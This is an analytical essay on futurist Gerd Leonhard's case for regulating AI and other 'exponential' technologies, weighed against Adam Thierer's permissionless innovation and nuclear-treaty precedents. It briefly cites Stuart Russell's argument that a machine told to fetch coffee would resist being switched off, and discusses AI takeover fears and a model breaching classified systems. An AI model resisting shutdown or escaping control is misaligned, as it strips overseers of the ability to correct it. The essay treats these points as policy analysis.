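# Gerd Leonhard on regulating exponential technologies and AI

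## Who Gerd Leonhard is and what he wants regulated

Gerd Leonhard, born in Bonn in 1961, is a German futurist, keynote speaker and film-maker who lives in Zurich. He wants governments to set binding rules for artificial intelligence (AI) and several other technologies before they mature, and he wants nobody to build a machine that outperforms people at most tasks until it is safe to do so. Chace recounts in *London Futurist Podcast with Gerd Leonhard* that Leonhard left Germany for the United States in 1982 to study music, set up one of the first internet-based music businesses, and built a speaking career on that. According to an interview on an industry site, Siemens' *The Good Future of AI is Human Augmentation, Not Replacement* (2025), his book *The Future of Music* (2005) described access to songs by subscription, "music like water", before Spotify existed. His best-known book, *Technology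 vs. Humanity*, followed in 2016. He runs The Futures Agency, and the speakers' bureau Grupo BCC, in *Gerd Leonhard*, credits him with nearly 2,000 engagements in more than 60 countries since 2004.

He earns his living as a speaker, and his clients have included large technology companies. He has published talks, slides, essays, films and interviews, but no technical research. Some of the interviews are a form of marketing. Müller's *Es ist für eine Regulierung der Superintelligenz nicht zu spät* (2025) ("It is not too late to regulate superintelligence") appeared in a sponsored supplement of the Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, and Westernacher's *The future of AI, Global Collaboration, New Economic Logic* ran in *Quest*, the software consultancy's corporate magazine. Much of what he presents on AI risk comes from other people. He explains in *My recent presentation on Artificial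 General Intelligence* (2024) that he used "a ton of clips" of Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and others for two live-streamed sessions in July 2024.

Leonhard's work is good evidence of what he thinks and of the form in which arguments about AI reach a business audience, but weak evidence of how AI systems behave. Chace notes that Leonhard prides himself on rigorous use of research and data, but the numbers he gives in conversation need checking. He told Westernacher that 400 million people die of obesity and diabetes every year, which is roughly six times the number who die of all causes. "There really is no such thing as predictions", he told a Polish podcaster in 2026 (Jazdzewski, in *Tech for Humanity with Gerd Leonhard*). He says he observes what is happening and looks five to ten years out.

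### The technologies on his list

Leonhard calls technologies "exponential" when he expects their power to keep doubling. In his 2021 essay *Too much of a good thing can be a very bad thing*, he wrote that the fields taking off included AI, human genome editing, geo-engineering (deliberate intervention in the climate), longevity research and human enhancement. For *Beyond AI*, a 2025 keynote in Cyprus, he also listed quantum computing, nuclear fusion and robotics.

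Leonhard groups these technologies loosely. In *The Next 10 Years* (2021), a policy paper for the European Liberal Forum, he argues that change is exponential by citing Moore's law, under which computing power doubles roughly every two years, and similar rules of thumb for optical fibre and the value of networks. These all concern computing and communication, and he gives no doubling rate for geo-engineering or genome editing. His case for regulating those two is that nobody could undo a failure. For the same reason, he says people should perhaps never try them or pursue human-level AI.

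He mostly wants to restrict particular uses of these technologies, not shut down whole fields. His model is genome editing, where he thinks society has already separated acceptable uses from forbidden ones. He told Müller that intervening to treat disease usually makes sense, while breeding a "super-baby" with the same methods is forbidden. He added that AI and quantum computing lack any such steering. For AI, that was an overstatement by November 2025, since the European Union had adopted its AI Act the year before. His 2021 essay lists a few uses he would ban outright, including weapons that kill without human supervision, genetic engineering of people for military purposes, and face recognition for "dubious commercial purposes".

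### Yes, yes but, no unless

Leonhard put a three-step rule for AI itself on one slide of *AI Futures*, the deck for the July 2024 sessions: "IA: Yes", then "AI: Yes, but", then "AGI: NO, unless".

IA stands for intelligent assistance, his name for software that does limited tasks for people. He gave Westernacher the example of Google Maps, and in the 2021 policy paper he mentioned scheduling, screening and translating simple texts. His definition of AI, the middle step, comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who describes it as computer systems that turn information and data into knowledge. The program he praises in the 2021 essay for detecting skin cancer more accurately than doctors would belong here. He doesn't explain the "but" on the slide, but elsewhere he makes human control the condition. He told Jazdzewski that a doctor can use AI to get up to speed, but a person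 has to make the decision.

Leonhard uses OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), autonomous systems that surpass human capabilities "in the majority of ...". He cannot point to an existing system that he accepts as AGI, so his example for the third step is hypothetical, a system able to take over most paid work. Beyond AGI is superintelligence, which he defines by quoting the philosopher Nick Bostrom as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". He connects the two because he expects a sufficiently general system to keep improving itself, and he doubts that anyone could stop this once it had begun. He therefore says "no" to AGI but "yes, but" to a program that is merely powerful.

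The boundaries were blurry in 2024 and are blurrier now. By late 2026 a single general-purpose model can plan a route, translate a letter, suggest a diagnosis and then work alone on a software project that would take a skilled person a day or more. The first two jobs are plainly IA. The last is hard to place, because Leonhard's own material offers two different tests. For Siemens, he sharply distinguished AI that assists from AI that acts as an autonomous agent, which is a test of independence. OpenAI's definition also requires breadth. A coding agent that runs unsupervised for a day passes the first test but may still fall well short of the second. His slides for *The Good Future* (2024) put an exclamation mark after "Tool" and a question mark after "Agent", which is honest about the uncertainty but would not help a regulator much.

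The definitions of AGI he cites also conflict. OpenAI's covers the majority of economically valuable tasks and does not exclude physical ones such as lifting, nursing and building. In the same July 2024 deck he quotes Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, whose definition requires expert-level problem-solving but excludes anything that requires physical action. A program with no body could meet Bengio's standard and still fall short of OpenAI's, if enough paid work is physical. In *Defining artificial general intelligence* (2024) he reposted a description by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to prove unsolved theorems. AI systems have since proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, so that part of the description is already met. In *Was also ist AGI (künstliche allgemeine Intelligenz)?*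 (2025) he collected several more definitions, along with a remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman that AGI is "a weakly defined term". Bergmann and Downie (2024), in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, likewise report no academic consensus on what would qualify. These disagreements don't make the "NO, unless" rule wrong, but it cannot bind anybody until someone settles on a test that a developer could fail.

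Leonhard sometimes draws the boundary differently, saying people should pursue "competence not consciousness". This doesn't separate safe systems from dangerous ones as well as he wants. His July 2024 deck contains Russell's argument that a machine told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. In that argument, the machine can be dangerous through competence alone, without feeling or experiencing anything, so a competent system without consciousness could still belong on the "no" side.

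A fair amount of the job loss Leonhard fears would come from IA, which he treats as harmless and has already said yes to. In *Beyond AI* he defined IA as "smarter software" for four purposes, one of which is automation, and on another slide he equated AGI with "systematic job destruction". Yet he told Siemens that perhaps half of the world's 20 million call-centre jobs would go to machines, and that does not require AGI.

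### How his main worry moved

In *The Next 10 Years*, published in March 2021, Leonhard wrote that the greatest danger from AI "really lies in us becoming too much like them", by which he meant people turning into "machine-readable subjects run by algorithms". He ranked this above the risks that AI would steal jobs, take over or kill people. Machine takeover already concerned him, though. He called for an AGI treaty in the same paper, and two months later he warned that an "intelligence explosion" might be irreversible.

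OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Early in 2023, in *Generative AI, ChatGPT, Dalle2 et al* (2023), Leonhard asked whether a step towards AGI would mean "lights out" for humanity or whether it was all just for fun, and described himself as ambivalent for the moment. He is no longer ambivalent in the Westernacher interview. It is undated, but he discusses ChatGPT in it and reposted it in April 2025 as *Gerd Leonhard Interview* (2025), so he must have given it between ChatGPT's release and then. In the interview he speaks of "three extinction events" but names only two, climate change and intelligent machines taking over. He says that if the machines take over, "we're immediately finished, all of us", and that an AI would notice people about as much as a hiker notices ants.

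In July 2024 the title slide of Leonhard's *AI Futures* read "HALT AGI ?". Further on, he asked whether humanity could "relinquish" AGI, a word he took from Bill Joy, the co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who proposed in 2000 that people give up certain lines of research. He also quoted an opposing passage that urges regulators to deal with current problems and leave superintelligence aside. His links page, *HALT AGI!*, goes further than asking. On it he calls for a halt "until it's safe to proceed", urges visitors to sign the statement against superintelligence, and links to a call for international red lines. In November 2025 he told Müller that nobody would survive an arms race for superintelligence.

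Leonhard has added an activist's worry about extinction to his older, humanist worry about smartphones. In 2026 he still told Jazdzewski that people turning into machines was probably a greater danger than machines turning human.

Leonhard's one-paragraph contribution to an Elon University report that spring is entirely about the older fear. For the report, *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, Anderson and Rainie (2026) asked a non-random group of 386 experts how people will cope with AI. Leonhard expects most people to outsource their thinking and their social lives to AI and to escape into synthetic worlds, and he concludes that "Democracy will die under these circumstances." He proposes no law, treaty or institution. Anderson and Rainie list treaties and red lines among the recommendations to governments, but they attribute these to a share of the respondents and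 do not say that he was one of them, so the report is not evidence of his views on governance.

In *The rise of Super-Stupidity, the End of Solitude and more* (2026), Leonhard wrote that 82% of the report's experts regard individual adaptation as a finger in the dike, but the 82% had said that AI will play a significantly larger role in daily life within ten years. The strategist Roger Spitz used the word "superstupidity" in the report, and Leonhard has since adopted it for people who depend on systems they do not understand.

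The two fears call for different rules, and I think this is the least settled part of his position.

A treaty on AGI would do nothing about people who ask a chatbot whom to marry or how to vote, two of Leonhard's own examples from the podcast. Ordinary assistants already answer such questions, and "IA: Yes" allows them to. Leonhard partly recognizes this problem. He told Westernacher that even intelligent assistance needs guidelines, and in 2021 he wrote that everything should be as connected as necessary "but no more than that". His three-step rule doesn't account for either idea, because it sorts software by how powerful it is, and people can come to depend on quite weak programs.

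### What he still welcomes

Leonhard is still enthusiastic about most technology. In *AI and Machine Learning* (2023) he looked forward to 3D-printed organs, clean energy from nuclear fusion with the help of quantum computing, and a working day of three or four hours for many people by 2040. He told Westernacher that AI could help to cure cancer and find new medicines, and that refusing it altogether "would be stupid". In the March 2026 announcement of his film *Look Up Now* (Leonhard, in *Announcing my new film*) he added universal healthcare, biodiversity monitoring, wider access to education and help against hunger.

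In that announcement he also rejects the choice between "doomers", who expect AI to end in catastrophe, and "boomers", who expect it to bring abundance and want it sooner. He prefers "protopia", the writer Kevin Kelly's word for a future that gets a little better at each step. One reason is that the outcome is still open and depends on what people decide. According to Chace, Leonhard also fears that a negative outlook can itself create a negative future, and he told Jazdzewski that frightened people usually "vote for the wrong people".

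He does not always follow his own advice. In the same announcement, he compares AGI to an asteroid on a collision course with civilisation, "very likely to destroy us" if people ignore the warnings, though they may be able to harness it if they act. Like many of the doomers, he wants AGI halted until someone can show that it is safe. He shares most of the boomers' hopes for medicine, energy and education, and asks for rules to go with them.

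## His case against permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, an American technology-policy analyst, uses "the permission question" to mean whether inventors must get approval from officials before they release something new. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2014) argues that as a rule they should not have to. He thinks governments should let people experiment with new technologies and business models by default and deal with problems later, "if they develop at all". Anyone who wants to stop an invention beforehand should have to make a compelling case that it will do serious harm. He contrasts this with the precautionary principle, under which governments restrict or forbid an innovation until its developers can prove that it will harm nobody.

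The philosopher Max More's proactionary principle is close to Thierer's view. It came out of a 2004 conference where, *The Proactionary Principle* says, participants attacked the precautionary principle as "strongly biased against the technological progress" that people need to survive. According to the reference entry *Proactionary principle*, More's rule places the burden of proof on those who propose a restriction and requires them to weigh the benefits lost against the damage avoided. The sociologist Steve Fuller, who took up the idea, says in the Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two* that people do better to embrace risk as an opportunity than to fear it. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), Thierer treats More's principle and his own as the same permission to proceed. The two differ slightly, because the version on the Extropy Institute's site gives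 irreversible harms priority over temporary ones and Thierer's definition does not.

In his 2021 essay, Leonhard attacks Silicon Valley's readiness to "experiment with almost anything and ask for permission later", along with Mark Zuckerberg's old motto, "Move fast and break things". He does not use Thierer's phrase "permissionless innovation", but his target is much the same. The motto describes how a company behaves, though, while Thierer's principle concerns what a government allows, so a company can still take its time under the most permissive law. Leonhard is in direct conflict with Thierer because he wants binding rules as well as a change in companies' habits.

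### The doubling argument

Leonhard's reasoning has five steps:

1. The power of certain technologies keeps doubling.
2. The early doublings look harmless, because they are hard to tell from ordinary steady progress.
3. Later doublings add so much so quickly that people and institutions cannot keep up.
4. Some of the failures that follow are permanent.
5. Society therefore can't go on trying things out and correcting its mistakes.

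He illustrates the growth with a walk. Thirty ordinary steps get him across the street, he writes, while thirty "exponential" steps take him round the globe 26 times. The sum works if the first step is one metre long and each step is twice the length of the one before. The total is then 2³⁰ − 1 metres, or about 1.07 million kilometres, and the Earth's circumference is about 40,000 kilometres. After ten steps the walker has covered only one kilometre, and after twenty about 1,050. The thirtieth step alone accounts for half of the whole distance. (Leonhard is less careful elsewhere in the essay, where he counts five doublings from 1 to 16. There are four.)

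Not every technology on his list is doubling. In August 2026 he published *How well did Gerd Leonhard do with his observations and forecasts*, a review of his old forecasts that he had AI models prepare. It rates his "exponential premise", that humanity will change more in twenty years than in the previous 300, as correct so far. It rates brain implants as stalled because they remain medical devices, with a dozen or so trial participants at the company Neuralink. He warns that the models often confused his own forecasts with ones he had quoted, so the review is weak evidence either way. The premise also has ten years left to run, and there is no agreed way to measure such change.

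Leonhard also writes of a "take-off point" and a "pivot point" at which the curve turns dangerous. An exponential curve has no such point, because it rises by the same proportion in every period, and where it seems to bend upwards depends on the scale of the graph. A pivot exists only relative to something that grows more slowly, such as the capacity of legislatures and courts. Leonhard has this in mind when he quotes the biologist E. O. Wilson on "medieval institutions" and "god-like technology", as he did again in Barcelona in November 2026 (*Gerd Leonhard's Keynote on AI and the Human Future*). The European Union's AI Act supports his point about speed. It took about three years to go from proposal to law, and anything that doubles every two years nearly triples in that time.

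Experts do misjudge this kind of growth. In *Radical Optionality*, a paper on how to regulate AI, Winter and Bullock note that forecasters underestimated solar power for more than a decade, repeatedly expecting it to level off while the industry grew by roughly 25% a year. But the result those forecasters missed was cheap clean energy. Leonhard's own example of acceleration is similar. Researchers developed Covid vaccines in twelve months instead of the usual decade, and he expects six weeks or less to be enough by the early 2030s. In both cases capability grew very fast without a matching growth in harm. Doubling makes a technology more consequential, but people still have to find out whether the consequences are bad.

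Doubling does show how little warning there may be. Three steps before the end, Leonhard's walker has been round the Earth just over three times and has more than 23 circuits to go. A regulator who waits until a problem is plainly large may have very little time left. That matters far more if the damage is permanent than if someone can repair it afterwards.

### Which failures would be permanent

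The argument therefore rests on irreversibility, and Leonhard's cases differ widely on this.

Leonhard's case against permissionless innovation fits AGI best, provided that AGI would lead to the intelligence explosion he fears. He wrote in 2021 that people will probably not have "the luxury of dabbling in AGI" and then recovering from failure. If the explosion produced a system that worked against people, they might get no second attempt. But the explosion is a forecast, and not all of his newer warnings about AI depend on it. In *Gerd Leonhard's New Keynote on the AI Emergency Explained* (2026), he says that a mistake by autonomous agents could "spread globally before anyone understands what happened". His worry there is speed, and engineers can often repair software after a fast worldwide failure, even if some victims never recover what they lost.

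Germline editing changes eggs, sperm or embryos, so later generations inherit the result. The change is permanent for the child and perhaps for the descendants. However, an edit would spread through the population only as fast as people have children, so there would be decades in which to stop making more edits. The case for caution does not depend on exponential progress, since one clumsy edit with existing tools would be enough to cause lasting harm. Edits to ordinary body cells end with the patient, so "human genome editing", the label Leonhard usually uses, includes many edits that do not meet his own condition.

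Leonhard imagines rogue states and private groups experimenting with the weather and doing permanent damage to the atmosphere. Whether geo-engineering would do lasting damage depends on the method. Reflective particles sprayed into the stratosphere would mostly fall out within a couple of years, so a small, brief trial would probably leave little behind. But stopping suddenly after decades of spraying would be dangerous, because the warming that the particles had masked would return quickly.

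Social media does not meet the condition, at least as he describes it in 2021. He calls Facebook "deeply corrosive" and compares overuse to addiction, but he adds that societies have learned to handle addictive drugs through laws, regulation and custom. They did so slowly, by trial and error, and with great harm along the way. Social media is his best evidence that a product that seems harmless can turn out badly, but it gives him little reason to think the harm can't be corrected.

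At times Leonhard counts on learning from failure. In an interview about his book on the website Simpleweb, he predicted "incidents that will catalyse us to take action", such as military robots shooting people without human involvement. Expecting accidents to produce better rules still means relying on trial and error for those technologies. He can consistently reject that approach for AGI, where the first accident might leave no chance to learn from it.

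In *Must-Read* (September 2026), Leonhard praised a post by Ron Bodkin on "gradual disempowerment", the idea that people could lose control of their future through many small advances in AI, without any single disaster. If that is right, trial and error fails for a different reason, because no individual step looks like an error. The dangerous group would then include everyday assistants, since dependence on them, his older worry, could also become permanent. This argument does not rely on exponential doubling either, since people could give up control slowly.

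Irreversibility can also count against strong controls, because a government able to stop research everywhere might be as hard to undo as the technology it was set up to prevent. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* discusses Bostrom's comparison of inventions to balls drawn from an urn, one of which may be a black ball that wrecks civilisation. Statistics on past draws cannot settle whether the urn contains a black ball. The essay concludes that Bostrom's remedy, a much more powerful global government, would probably increase the overall risk of catastrophe.

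### Thierer's case for letting people try

Thierer's book, published two years before *Technology vs. Humanity*, contains the fullest case for the policy Leonhard rejects.

Thierer begins with the benefits that people never see because rules prevent them. US rules barred commercial use of the internet until 1989, and in 1982 an MIT handbook warned students that sending e-mail for profit over its forerunner, the ARPAnet, was "both anti-social and illegal". Thierer thinks the people behind the ban meant well but couldn't imagine what they were preventing. Online shops, search engines and social networks followed after the ban ended. People couldn't feel the lack of these services before they existed, so he thinks regulators underestimate the benefits that caution prevents.

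He takes from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky the point that someone who must know an experiment's outcome before starting it can never start. Doing nothing is also risky, because existing dangers keep hurting people when nobody is free to try a remedy.

Thierer also objects to worst-case thinking. He argues that a creative person can always string unlikely events together into a disaster, and that laws written to prevent every imagined disaster would also prevent the best outcomes. He cites the American panic over online pornography in 1995, which grew out of a single badly flawed study. In 2006 the House of Representatives passed a bill to keep social networks out of schools and libraries for fear of sexual predators, a danger he considers greatly inflated. The bill received 410 votes in the House but died in the Senate. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer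 and Barkley, 2024) describes much of the alarm about AI in 2023 and 2024 as the same kind of panic.

When harm occurs, Thierer prefers education, social pressure, industry norms and existing law. He suggests that property, nuisance and negligence law, together with "peeping Tom" statutes, could already cover most of what critics fear from private drones. He applied the same idea to AI in testimony to a House subcommittee in September 2025. Thierer (2025) accused European regulators of treating entrepreneurs as "guilty until proven innocent" and argued that American states can use general laws to police harmful uses after they occur.

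Thierer has most recently criticized a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, a proposal similar to Leonhard's call for a halt. In *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism*, Thierer and Thielman (2026) object to the bill's prison terms of up to 20 years, its pause with no fixed end and its new federal department to control the technology. They contrast these measures with a projected $10.3 trillion of investment in AI between 2025 and 2032.

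Thierer overstates part of this case. He told Congress that regulation had "devastated the European digital economy", but Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, find the evidence from Europe mixed. They find more consistent evidence that uncertainty about the rules discourages investment, especially by smaller firms.

Thierer also allows exceptions. He wrote in 2014 that lawmakers have sometimes restricted a technology in advance because it posed an extreme and direct threat to physical well-being, though he called such cases "extremely rare". In his 2025 testimony he proposed that federal standards bodies oversee the safety of the most advanced AI models, with more money and authority if Congress agrees. So he could accept advance rules for AGI if he thought the threat was real. He and Leonhard disagree more about how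 much evidence of a catastrophic threat is enough than about what to do once it is proven.

Leonhard's texts allow a fair answer on that point. People could correct the mistakes in Thierer's examples, including the internet ban itself. Existing law acts after harm has occurred, and it needs an identifiable culprit and somebody left to sue. The R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarizes Thierer's position as holding that experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses "a concrete, near-term threat". With a technology that keeps doubling, a threat may become concrete only shortly before it becomes enormous. This is the strongest use of the doubling argument, but anyone can imagine almost any technology growing until it is dangerous, so Leonhard needs a way to tell serious forecasts from the panics that Thierer describes.

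### The balance in chapter 8

In chapter 8 of *Technology vs. Humanity*, excerpted in *New Podcast: Discussing Proaction versus Precaution*, Leonhard proposes a "thoughtful and humanist balance" between precaution and proaction. He argues that an approach that worked when a technology was going from 0.01 to 0.02, or from one to two, may fail when it goes from four to 128, which would take ten years at the pace of Moore's law. But he also warns that too much precaution may "paralyze us with fear", with each restraint leading to another. Bans could drive advanced research underground and make criminals of the researchers, even though humanity might have a duty to pursue some of their work, such as a way to end cancer.

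Leonhard's idea of precaution is also milder than the one Thierer attacks. Leonhard means considering the possible consequences before going ahead, whereas Thierer means a ban that lasts until the developer has proved there is no harm. A government could require the first, for instance through a published risk assessment, without imposing the second.

His warning about underground research applies to his own proposals. The dangers he lists in the chapter include rogue nations and a laboratory in "a not-so-transparent country" that learns to program superhumans. They would ignore a permit system in Zurich or Washington. *Radical Optionality* also describes the risk that strict regulation will push AI work to places with less oversight. This is one reason Leonhard wants treaties as well as national laws.

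Leonhard wrote in 2021 that proaction and precaution must be "constantly balanced", but that does not establish who bears the burden of proof. Thierer and More put it on whoever wants a restriction, while a strict precautionary rule puts it on the developer. Constantly rebalancing the rules could also create the uncertainty that Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen blame for lost investment. Leonhard's demand that AGI wait "until it's safe" clearly puts the burden on developers, but he has no equally clear rule for the many less advanced systems. He could base one on irreversibility, requiring developers to show safety where a failure would be permanent and critics to show harm everywhere else. He has not proposed this, but it would fit most of his examples.

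Kevin Kelly, from whom Leonhard borrowed the word "protopia", argues on his blog The Technium that small, precise experiments miss the side effects that appear once many people use a technology. He concludes that people should try new things at once and keep testing them for as long as they exist, because nobody can ever declare a technology "proven safe". Kelly's observation about side effects supports Leonhard's fear, since AGI's decisive side effect might appear only at full scale, when it is too late to act. But it also weakens his case for a halt "until it's safe". If no test can prove a system safe, developers can never meet that condition, and the halt becomes a permanent ban unless someone defines an acceptable level of risk.

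## The nuclear comparison and his call for international treaties

Leonhard's model for international rules is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). He was already using it around the time of *Technology vs. Humanity*, when he told Simpleweb that countries had built their nuclear agreements "very painfully over the last 50 years" and would need the same for new technologies.

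### From a memorandum to a safety council

In his March 2021 policy paper, Leonhard complained that humanity had taken 22 years after the bomb to produce a non-proliferation treaty. He asked for similar treaties on AGI and human genome engineering, preferably before any "disastrous trigger events". Two months later he added geo-engineering to the list and proposed "an international memorandum on AGI" as a first step, but didn't say what it should contain. In the same piece he proposed bans on autonomous weapons and military genetic engineering as the minimum he thought every country could accept, and gave the world ten years to agree.

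The genetic ban would probably be the easier of the two, since no army is known to depend on engineered soldiers. The weapons ban is harder to police. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that people can barely tell an autonomous attack drone from a peaceful one. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, fighters quickly turned commercial drones into weapons.

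Leonhard was more specific in the sponsored interview with Müller in November 2025, where he suggested a legal limit on the performance of the chips that could make superintelligence possible. He would allow AI as a tool but put "godlike" AI under strict global rules. He could think of no institution except the United Nations to do this, and said that the world might first have to set the UN up afresh. He said it was not too late, but that it might be by 2030 or even earlier.

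In March 2026 Leonhard called for a new "NPT moment" and a "Mission Control for Humanity" that would decide what AI may do, and who is in charge, before anyone builds AGI. A month later Anthropic held back its Mythos model because it was so good at finding flaws in software. Leonhard responded in *‘Terrifying warning sign’* by demanding "a global AI safety council NOW, not a Manhattan Project!" Nolan (2025) reports in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’* that Schmidt and two co-authors had already warned that treating the AI race like the Manhattan Project could backfire.

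Leonhard doesn't say who would sit on the council or whether governments would have to obey it. The most practical idea in his post comes from the analyst Azeem Azhar, whom he quotes at length. Azhar thinks AI has no adequate equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and suggests starting with compulsory outside testing of AI models before release.

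### The bargain in the NPT

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. Five states that had already tested nuclear weapons (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) kept them. These states promised not to transfer the weapons to others and to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology.

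The IAEA checks the second promise. A member without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material, and inspectors count and monitor it to confirm that none has gone into bombs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the treaty has 191 members and that the IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities. Even so, India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, acquired nuclear weapons, as did North Korea, which joined and then left.

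### What the comparison supports

Leonhard draws two lessons from this history, that rivals can agree and that waiting is expensive.

Leonhard told Westernacher, "We had two of them, big disaster", and said that people then decided they had to collaborate to survive. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on the NPT in the middle of the Cold War, but they gave up little, because both kept their arsenals and neither wanted other countries to get nuclear weapons. Leonhard is asking for something harder, because he wants nobody to build AGI yet, and the countries closest to it would have to give up an advantage they have not yet gained.

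His proposal is therefore a prohibition, most similar to treaties that ban a weapon for everyone. Scher and colleagues cite the protocol on blinding laser weapons, which forbids their use and transfer, as a precedent for acting early. The record of such bans is mixed. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, but secretly ran a huge weapons programme. The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, and its members have verifiably destroyed most of the 97 production facilities they declared.

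Leonhard told Westernacher that people can't "wait for the bomb before we start talking about the bomb". (He also said that millions died in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but most estimates are between 110,000 and 210,000.) Governments began talking almost immediately after the bombings. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy at the UN, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms. Distrust caused much of the delay, so starting talks on AGI early would not guarantee a quick treaty. The delay still did harm, because the number of nuclear powers grew from one in 1945 to at least five by 1970.

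An AI treaty would also need a much higher success rate than the NPT. Most people count the NPT as a success because far fewer states have the bomb than once seemed likely. Scher and colleagues regard a single superintelligence, built by anyone, as about as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange. By that standard, an AI treaty with four failures would be useless.

Leonhard's 2026 list of occasions when humanity "hit the pause-button" also includes genome editing, cloning and the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The pause on genome editing failed once, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018. The Montreal Protocol is a better example, but manufacturers could switch to other chemicals and had less to lose than AI companies do. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) contrasts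 a market of about $10 billion for the banned chemicals with a stock-market value of $4 trillion for the chip designer Nvidia. Market size and stock-market value are different measures, so the comparison is rough, but AI companies clearly have far more money at stake.

Leonhard himself says the biggest difference from nuclear weapons is that AI is easier to obtain and copy. He told Westernacher that nobody can simply go and buy plutonium, whereas "AI is code", and he imagined a briefcase-sized nuclear device that anyone could copy 5,000 times. In *Technology is exponential but humans are not*, which the speakers' bureau Speakers Inc reposted, he quotes the news site Axios as saying that AI and biotechnology are far harder to control than nuclear weapons because they have both good and bad uses.

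He is right about copying a finished model, but training a leading one takes thousands of specialised chips, which are scarce physical objects that inspectors can count. Once developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall them. Scher and colleagues accept that this is true of many of the 50 to 100 large models that existed in mid-2025. A treaty therefore has to apply before training, and the obvious target is the hardware, which is where Leonhard's chip proposal at least starts.

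### Why slower chips would not be enough

Leonhard compared his limit on chips to a rule barring civilian use of reactors that produce a certain kind of plutonium. The nuclear system mostly relies on monitoring instead. Every ordinary uranium-fuelled reactor makes some plutonium, and the IAEA's main job is to track the material. The equivalent for AI would be to track the chips and what their owners do with them.

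Limiting the speed of each chip would not limit the total computing used to train a model, because developers can connect more chips. That total is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and how long they run. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 990 trillion operations a second, or 8.6 × 10¹⁹ a day. Training a model with 10²⁴ operations would take 1,170 of these chips about ten days at full speed. If the law allowed only a tenth of that speed, 11,700 chips could do the same work in ten days.

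The developer would pay more for hardware and electricity, and would lose time moving data between so many chips. That might stop a small company, but not a rich one or a government. The United States has tried something similar by restricting China's access to advanced chips, but Vaynman and Volpe note that the Chinese company DeepSeek still produced competitive models.

Any fixed limit on computing also gets weaker with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after three years, permitted hardware could train a model that would have needed 27 times as much computing when the limit began.

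### A detailed version of the treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Their draft shows how much Leonhard's idea would involve.

Their treaty would forbid any new training run above 10²⁴ total operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. This is strict enough that it would have banned new models of a size that companies were already releasing in 2025, since DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. The amount of computing is a crude substitute, but unlike Leonhard's "NO, unless," it gives a regulator a test that a developer can fail.

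They also limit groups of chips rather than single chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a declared facility open to inspection. At full capacity, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a cluster small enough to escape the rule would be too slow to be much use for a forbidden run.

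The United States and China would lead the coalition. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve each monitored training run in writing. Members could call for inspections of suspicious sites. The treaty would also ban research into better training methods, because such research would keep weakening the limits. Members would first respond to violators with diplomacy and sanctions. In a talk, Scher also considers destroying violators' infrastructure.

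This is very different from a memorandum. It also differs from Leonhard's preference for a renewed UN, since Scher and colleagues want few governments in charge so that the rules can change quickly. The two ideas could be combined, as they were with the NPT, which the superpowers steered through a UN disarmament committee.

The draft suggests when a halt should end, which Leonhard describes only as "until it's safe". Possible conditions include several years of success in solving problems in alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), expert agreement that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades. In the meantime, people could keep using existing models, and developers could build specialised systems for medicine or driving. That fits Leonhard's wish to keep AI as a tool, but general models would stop improving, and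 he would lose some of the scientific progress he hopes for.

The draft may already be out of date. In August 2025 Scher said that, to his knowledge, nobody had yet trained a dangerous model, so a ban on large training runs could be enough. Once such models existed, a treaty would have to control their use too. Miotti's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) quotes the head of the US National Security Agency as saying that Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. A treaty that covers only training now looks too narrow, at least for cyberattacks.

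### Rivalry and inspections

Müller asked Leonhard whether it was an illusion to expect great powers in an arms race to accept strict rules. Leonhard answered with his warning that nobody would survive such a race. Scher and colleagues develop the same point, arguing that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, but a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill its owner as well. If Washington and Beijing believed this, each would have a selfish reason to stop. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither was worried enough.

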